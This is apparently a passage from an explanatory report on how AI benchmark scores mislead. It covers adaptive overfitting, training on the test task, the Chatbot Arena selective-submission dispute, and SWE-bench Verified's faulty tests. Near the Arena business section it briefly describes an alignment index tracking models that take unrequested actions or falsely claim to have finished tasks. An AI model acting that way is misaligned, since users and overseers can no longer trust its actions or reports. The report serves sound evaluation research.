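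This seems to contradict what competitors report. Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about overfitted public leaderboards, and entries sometimes drop many places when the final results come out. Roelofs and colleagues point out that luck can cause such drops without any overfitting. If 200 entries lie within half a point of each other, a small random change in each score will reshuffle them. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the site, also finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variation.

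Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. MMLU is larger than that, but many tests for language models are far smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and each year's AIME, a mathematics contest that developers use as a benchmark, has 30.

### Why the worst case did not happen

The majority-vote attack on a leaderboard works because the coin-toss answer sheets have unrelated errors. Real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. Two models that are each right 75.6% of the time, with unrelated errors, would match in this way on 0.756² + 0.244², or about 63% of images. Across the real pairs, the average match expected from unrelated errors was 62%,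 but the observed average was 85%.

If a hundred models give nearly the same answers, a test set that happens to overstate one model's accuracy will overstate the accuracy of them all, so the developer has far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a lucky score. For a test set of 50,000 images, the usual bound allows about 257,000 models before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Mania and colleagues show that similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. That calculation assumes that nobody chose a model in response to earlier scores. Their result for models chosen that way requires all the models a researcher might have tried to be similar, which is much harder to check.

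Other explanations probably contribute. Researchers often ignore results that don't beat the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test set, much as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does. ImageNet researchers also trained on the same images with similar methods, so they could produce only a limited range of models.

### Language models on new questions

That last explanation does not apply to language models, because their developers choose the training data as well as the method. They also have more to gain from a high score than most academic researchers did.

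Rankings can stay much the same on tasks that testers have held back. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares public and held-out tasks for 25 entries on a leaderboard of AI agents. The two scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was 0.87, meaning that about 20 of the 300 possible pairs of entries changed places. This is good evidence that the tasks are consistent, but weaker evidence about how rankings would change under commercial pressure, because developers had had little time to work on a benchmark published the same month.

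Different benchmarks for the same kind of work agree less well. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) looks at GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether an agent can make software run faster. Eight submissions appeared on both leaderboards, which ranked 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. The rank of one submission, labelled GPT-5, differed by five places. Applying a GSO-style scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced the disagreements from nine to six, so at least part of the difference came from how the benchmarks counted success rather than from overfitting to either one.

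Some coding benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, keep releasing new problems, and some organisers hold back part of a puzzle collection. Models may again score lower on the unseen problems because those problems are harder.

As with GSM1k, testers therefore have to look for models whose scores fall more than those of comparable models. On the ImageNet line, for example, a model that scores 80% on the old images should score about 69% on the new ones, so an 11-point drop is normal. If it scored 60% instead, it would be nine points below the line, and testers could reasonably suspect overfitting or contamination. This method cannot detect a problem that affects every model equally.

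Even a huge drop in scores can be uninformative about overfitting. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment with obscure programming languages, models without repeated attempts and feedback solved none of the problems above the easiest of four levels, and giving them three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on material that resembles the test without containing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and do not consider it malpractice. Some developers add instructions and answers to the early stages of training. Others rewrite ordinary text as questions, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

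*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to select training documents that resemble benchmark examples. The method takes 10 million documents from a much larger collection and scores each by its similarity to examples from chosen benchmarks. A classifier learns to predict these scores and ranks the whole collection, and the developer trains the model on the documents near the top. Even these documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so a search for leaked questions would flag few of them.

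To measure the effect of such practices, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet gone through the later training that turns them into chatbots. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe these practices in their reports. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

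Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored no better than guessing now scored clearly above that level.

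The team also created a gap on purpose by training copies of the older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further again removed the difference.

Leaked questions could in principle explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. In cloze evaluation, the tester leaves out the list and takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They tried both formats on MMLU and two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

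| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models with listed options | Gap with cloze evaluation | Gap with listed options after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 points | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The newer models outscored the older ones when the test listed answer options, but their advantage almost disappeared without the options. If they had memorised the answers, they should have kept at least part of that advantage. The better explanation is that they had become good at multiple-choice tests and did not know much more than the older models.

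After the extra training, the improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power was only about a sixth as large as it had first appeared. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the research models called Pythia, but now all three families scored about the same for the same computing power. This comparison leaves out a practical gain. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after using similar computing power in training, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

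### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy on a larger scale. They trained 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 versions, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models before and after. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from a Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders fell, on average, from about 24% to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

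The improvement is convincing, but the final level of agreement may be higher than a buyer should expect. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a model above another that is a hundred times smaller. A buyer usually chooses between models that are closer in ability.

The choice of training material can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the model first on that question, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that agree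 with the majority of the model's own attempts.

They used this method to compare Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, those versions led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished once every model had the same practice. A version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so practice on the test format does not explain every gain from later training.

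Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by having models practise on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half, and found nearly equal scores. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the Qwen model could already complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, and the practice may have helped it recall answers from both halves. But they found a similar pattern in Llama models, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

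### Preparation or distortion?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend training on the kind of task a benchmark tests by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone do it instead of banning it. Athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. There is a good case for treating AI developers the same way, because nobody can reliably detect or forbid training on benchmark-like tasks, and a customer who needs arithmetic problems solved is better off with a model that has practised them.

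The comparison with altitude training is weaker when the practice improves only the test result. Altitude training also helped athletes elsewhere, but skill at choosing among four options has little use outside multiple-choice tests. A buyer who takes a 7-point lead on MMLU as a sign of wider knowledge or better office work will be disappointed.

Which view is right depends on the tasks the model will be used for. Fresh questions can reveal memorised answers, but not training on the test task, because that training improves the model at questions of that kind. A new set of MMLU-style questions would show much the same 7-point lead. Training on the test task is not a problem for an insurer that tests models on a random sample of its own claims, since a developer who trains for that test is training for the insurer's work.

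The insurer may still have to decide whether to test models as delivered or after extra training. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a model directly if the buyer will use it unchanged, and giving all candidates equal training first if the buyer will adapt the one it chooses. Wang and Heckel report that base models did badly on a test of diagnosis from patient records but were about as accurate as doctors after extra training. A hospital that planned to adapt a model could have rejected a good candidate because of its initial score. Equal training is possible only if the developers allow it, and the buyer has to pay for it.

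### Which model is better, and how good is it?

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from the image benchmarks that rankings, not accuracy figures, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* uses the same distinction to reconcile critics of benchmarks with their defenders. The critics are right that the level of a score is fragile, but the order of models can still be stable, as the defenders argue.

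An acceptance rule with a pass mark depends on a model's absolute score, which is more fragile than its ranking. Suppose a buyer in 2019 had required 80% on ImageNet. The best models would have passed on the original images with almost 83%, failed on the rebuilt set with 72%, and probably passed again on the set of images that workers picked most often. The models would have been the same each time, and nobody would have cheated. A buyer who asked only whether one of these models was better than AlexNet would have got the same answer from all three sets.

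Hardt's own later work shows that the lesson applies less broadly to language models. A ranking may carry over to new questions of the same kind, as it did for the AI agents with their held-out tasks. It carries over much less well to a different benchmark, even one for a similar skill, unless all the models have had the same preparation. In the study of 61 models, agreement between two mathematics benchmarks rose from only 0.55 to 0.84 after the extra training.

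Stable rankings also help least at the top, where scores differ little. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the original leader came third and the model originally ranked fourth came first. The two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

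## What did the 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena show about selective submission?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Users write their own questions, so developers have no fixed test set to memorise. But developers can still submit selectively, because they can test many versions of a model in private.

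In spring 2025, researchers accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies publish only their best results, and the Arena rejected most of their claims. Both sides accepted that companies tested many versions in private. They disagreed about how much this raised scores and whether it was unfair.

### How votes become ratings

An Arena user types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

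Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model *i* has a strength *πᵢ*, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *πᵢ* / (*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*)

Suppose three models have strengths of 1, 2 and 4. The middle model beats the weakest two times in three, and the strongest beats the middle one equally often. The strongest beats the weakest four times in five. In practice nobody knows the strengths, so a program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can also compare two models that have never been paired in a vote, as long as a chain of pairings with other models connects them.

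The Arena converts strengths into points on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings:

score = 400 × log₁₀ *π* + a constant

Doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 20-point lead over a rival should win about 53% of their battles, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that the Maverick on the Arena was not the one Meta had released. The score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation.

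The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and announced that it was updating its policies. It also tested the version Meta had released. According to AiNews, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

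Meta disclosed in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, that the 1417 score came from "an experimental chat version". But it praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost in the same sentence, so a buyer could easily have combined the score of one model with the price of another. The Arena's own rules should have prevented this confusion, because LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had published a policy a year earlier that limited the leaderboard to models that third parties could use.

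A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4's scores, according to Neowin, and a spokesperson said that Meta often tries out several variants. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. The words it quotes don't mention the Arena, but they describe what happened there, where customers got a different version from the one that earned the score.

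### Twenty-seven private versions

Weeks after the Maverick episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta had 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

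These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong maker. They also cover the weeks before a major Meta launch, so other companies may have looked more restrained than they were at other times. But nobody disputes that private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as a privilege of a few preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

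That is good evidence that the Arena did not reserve private testing for the largest companies. However, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. If only some developers knew they could do this, they still had an advantage over the others.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to the group's conference slides, it learned of private testing through its own submissions. The group stood to gain from rules that would restrain larger rivals, and the Arena was defending its own product. The numbers on both sides are therefore worth checking, and much of this needs only simple statistics.

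### How lucky is the best of 27?

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model. Their ratings will still differ, because each version is tested with different users, questions and opponents. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the developer gains an average of 20 points by choosing the highest-rated version.

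The standard error depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established ratings, it is roughly

standard error = 347 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of votes and 347 is 2 × 400 / ln 10. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. The next table shows how far luck alone would raise the best rating.

| Equal versions tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
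|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and reports a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The table's figure is 14, calculated as if every vote were a win or a loss. Ties make ratings less noisy, so the two figures agree well enough.

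Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their figures were inconsistent. One passage in the May 2025 version of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 model versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures cannot both be right, since testing more versions cannot lower the expected maximum score. The abstract and slides from the group's December 2025 presentation at the NeurIPS conference give no figure for the simulation.

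*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, objected that the simulation only drew random numbers around an average of 1200, so its result depended entirely on how widely the researchers spread them. The May version describes a fuller simulation, which generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but the objection about the spread still matters. Gaining 50 points by picking the best of 20 versions requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and gaining 100 points from 10 versions requires about 65. With 3,000 votes per version, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so nearly all of a spread that wide would have to come from real differences between the versions.

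The Arena is therefore right about the size of the gain from luck. But a gain of 10 to 20 points still matters near the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close.

### Does the advantage fade?

LMArena also argues that the luck disappears because models keep collecting votes after release. This is true in the long run, but how quickly the luck disappears depends on the number of new votes and whether the old ones still count.

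Until 2025 the Arena published a pretested model's rating once it had 2,000 votes, including those cast before its release. The rating of the luckiest of 27 equally strong versions would then have been about 16 points too high on the day of the announcement. If old and new votes were counted together, the error would have fallen to about 8 points after 2,000 further votes and about 1.6 after 18,000. If the Arena discarded the old votes, the error would be zero on average from the first new vote, though the rating would be noisier at first.

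The error is therefore largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention. Willison writes that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on these scores, and an investor who reads a launch announcement may not check the score again three months later. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) considers the Arena a good leaderboard but does not think the luckiest version's score is meaningful. With an error of 16 points, that seems too harsh if the model leads by 100 points but fair if it leads by 10.

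### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried selective submission on the real Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since each range extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each rating and 15 for the difference. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But Singh and colleagues already knew the copies were identical. Their point, also correct, was that a developer who can see both ratings can benefit from the noise by publishing the higher one, even when the error ranges overlap.

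The second part of the experiment used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their error ranges also overlap slightly, but the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, and two equal models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. So users probably preferred one version. The size of that preference is very uncertain with only one pair, and the May paper says it shows "the extreme ends" of the scores, which could exaggerate the gap.

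### Is it wrong to release the version that voters prefer?

A developer that picks the best of several versions usually gains from real differences between them as well as from luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured rating has a standard error of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 22 points (the square root of 20² + 10²), so the best one is about 45 points above the average. On average, four-fifths of that lead, or 36 points, is real and the other 9 points are luck.

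*Feedback on Figure 7* accuses Singh and colleagues of confusing these two effects and argues that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a good argument, because if a developer releases the version that voters preferred, customers get a model that people like more. The 36 points are as real as a gain from better training and will remain however many new votes are cast.

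Singh and colleagues illustrate the unfairness with two model families. Family A is weaker on average, but its developer tests many versions and publishes the best, which ranks above the only version that family B's developer submits. This is unfair to B's developer, who may have had a better version and should have had the same chance to find it. But a customer uses a single model, not the average of a family, so if A's best version really is better than the one B's developer released, the ranking is correct.

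This defence works only if the developer releases the version that earned the score, which Meta did not do with Maverick, and if the voters' preferences reflect what the buyer wants. Choosing among 27 versions by votes favours whatever wins votes, including length and cheerful formatting, and new votes from the same kind of users will confirm the choice. The Arena's "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, should help with the most obvious cases.

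The Arena's users also differ from most buyers. Singh and colleagues note that the users skew towards software developers, that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, and that a published set of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer. An insurer who wants accurate decisions on long claim files learns little from such votes. The luck in selective submission is a regressional Goodhart effect, and it disappears with fresh votes. Tuning a model to please voters is a causal Goodhart effect, which fresh votes on the same site cannot reveal.

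### Private tests also provide data

A developer whose model runs on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena users send it, so testing more versions brings in more prompts. When Cohere's researchers went from testing one version to testing three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

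Part of the imbalance came from how often the Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the leaders more data to help them stay ahead. LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because the figure left out Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and other open-weight models. By LMArena's count, open models made up 40.9%.

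To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each version got the same amount of training, but with a different share of Arena conversations in the data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

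| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while MMLU scores fell slightly. If Arena users voted as GPT-4o did, that rise would equal a gain of about 200 points on the Arena's scale.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it has a fixed list of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's human rankings. But a correlation found among models not trained for ArenaHard may not hold for models trained on similar questions, because the training could raise their scores from the automatic judge in particular. The objection is sound, and the 200-point figure is not a forecast. The May abstract described the 112% as a gain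 "on the arena distribution", while the NeurIPS abstract specifies ArenaHard.

The experiment still shows that training on Arena conversations helps a model with questions like those on the Arena. Memorised questions probably explain only a small part of the gain, because only about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close variants. Most of the gain must then come from learning what Arena users ask and which answers a judge prefers, which is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting and cite the flat MMLU scores. That evidence is weak, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without knowing more answers to a multiple-choice exam.

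### Models that stop playing

Singh and colleagues also criticised how the Arena retires old models. They found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring models can distort the ratings if users' questions change. The share of Arena prompts in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose model B beats model D nine times in ten on one type of question but only two times in ten on another. If the Arena retires D while most questions are of the first type, B's wins over D still raise B's rating, but D is no longer there to beat B when the second type becomes common. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three.

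The simulation proves that the problem can occur, but not that it changed any particular model's position on the real leaderboard. The differences in retirement rates are modest, and older open models may simply have fallen behind. The Arena now says it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a model that appears rarely, but it cannot supply votes on new kinds of question for a model that no longer appears.

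### What the Arena changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five recommendations. Arena has adopted parts of three and rejected the two that would have restricted selective submission most directly. The table compares all five with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban the withdrawal of scores, and publish results for every version tested | Not adopted: developers may withdraw unreleased models, and the Arena reports those results to them privately |
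| Set a public limit on private versions per developer | Not adopted: developers may test several versions, and the only limit is the system's capacity |
| Set clear criteria for retiring models | Partly adopted: a public list names retired models, but the policy gives only examples of reasons for retiring one |
| Choose models for battles more fairly | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions |
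| Disclose all tested models, retirements and rates of appearance | Partly adopted: the Arena discloses retirements, but not how many private versions each developer tested |

In mid-2025, the company revised LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* to add the explicit permission to test several versions and the list of retired models. In the same revision, it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the current policy, the company promises only "portions" of the data.

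The Arena addresses the problem of luck mainly by labeling scores. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The current rule is broader and marks a score as "preliminary" if the model was in any anonymous test before release, even as the only version. The label remains until the model has "enough" new votes, a number the Arena does not define. Separately, the Arena now shows a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the error in the scores, which makes small leads look less decisive.

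Readers can learn from a label that a score may be too high, but they would need the number of versions tested to estimate by how much. For a model with 1,000 votes, they could subtract up to 22 points if it was the best of 27 versions, and nothing if it was the only one. Publishing the number of versions would take the Arena little effort and would not stop anyone from testing. Developers might object that it reveals something about their plans, but the Arena could publish it after the launch. A limit on the number of versions is harder to justify on statistical grounds, because the expected gain from luck grows so slowly. With 3,000 votes each, going from 27 versions to 50 adds less than two points.

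The Arena has since tightened its rules to address the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. The Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Once testing of a public model has begun, neither the developer nor the Arena can stop it, and the Arena publishes the result.

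A smaller change also concerns what users are voting on. Under the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the developer of a public model could choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A developer could have used the prompt to ask for the kind of answer that wins votes, without changing the model. The October version no longer includes that permission.

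Private testing is still a large part of the site's work. The rules require at least one public model in every battle, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% may include a model that nobody can yet buy or download.

### The Arena as a business

The dispute did not hurt the company's growth. Arena raised $100 million in May 2025, within weeks of the paper, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It raised $200 million more in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By its own figures from June, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

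Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 that sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena users. Customers pay based on usage. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, more than three times the December figure, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

The Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. There is no evidence that paying customers get better ratings, and an evaluator that sold ranks would soon lose the trust that makes its data valuable. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the Arena's rules. To the extent that developers pay to evaluate unreleased versions, a strict limit on private versions would reduce the Arena's revenue, and a requirement to publish every result would make the service less attractive.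 Those are the two recommendations it did not adopt. The Arena had already defended private testing in 2025, before the paid service existed, so its position can be explained without this revenue, but the revenue now gives it another reason to maintain that position.

The company also released an alignment index with the October funding, meant to measure how far models depart from what people want in real use. It covers whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

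Selective submission could matter more for this index than for the main leaderboard. If developers can test unreleased versions on it, they can choose the one with the fewest recorded false claims. That version may be more honest, or its false claims may be harder for users to notice, and new votes from the same users would not show which.

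## What happened to SWE-bench Verified after it became a standard figure in model launches?

Chatbot Arena's scores depend on what its users like. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, seemed to offer firmer evidence because it scores models by whether their code passes automated tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers came to quote it whenever they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop quoting it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

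### From a bug report to a test question

The problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, often with new tests to check it, and the project's maintainers accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into a benchmark in three steps:

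1. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue and also altered the project's tests.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept the problem only if at least one test failed before and passed after.

This left 2,294 problems. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. It solves the problem if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests for the rest of the software still pass. In 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

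With this method, nobody has to invent questions or grade answers. But the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, usually their own. Jimenez and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a model may solve an issue differently from the original programmer, but some of the tests don't allow for that. They also noted that anyone could use the method to keep adding problems newer than a model's training data, although the benchmark that developers adopted was a fixed list.

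### Cutting 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 of the problems. Three people checked each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. Reviewers thought that the tests might fail valid solutions in 61.1% of cases and that the description was too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems in all, then picked the final 500 from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

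One of the faulty problems came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the software ignored an option called "copy". To pass, a model had to add a warning that the option would be removed, using the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the new set. Its score doubled because the test had changed. Most of the remaining problems were small. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

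### One score for sales and for safety

SWE-bench Verified scores regularly appeared in sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI, as well as in launch announcements, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). The article cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

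OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models and deciding how to deploy them. In 2024, SWE-bench was one of several tests for whether a model had reached the framework's "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously.

A test that fails correct code takes a few points off a model's score at launch. The same fault is more serious in a risk assessment, because it makes a capable model look less capable and therefore safer. OpenAI gave this as a reason for cleaning up the benchmark. Memorised solutions, by contrast, raise the score, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the problems. A score of 80% could therefore be too low because of bad tests, too high because of contamination, or about right because the two errors cancelled out.

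### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

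| Result of the audit | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demanded unstated details of how to write the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
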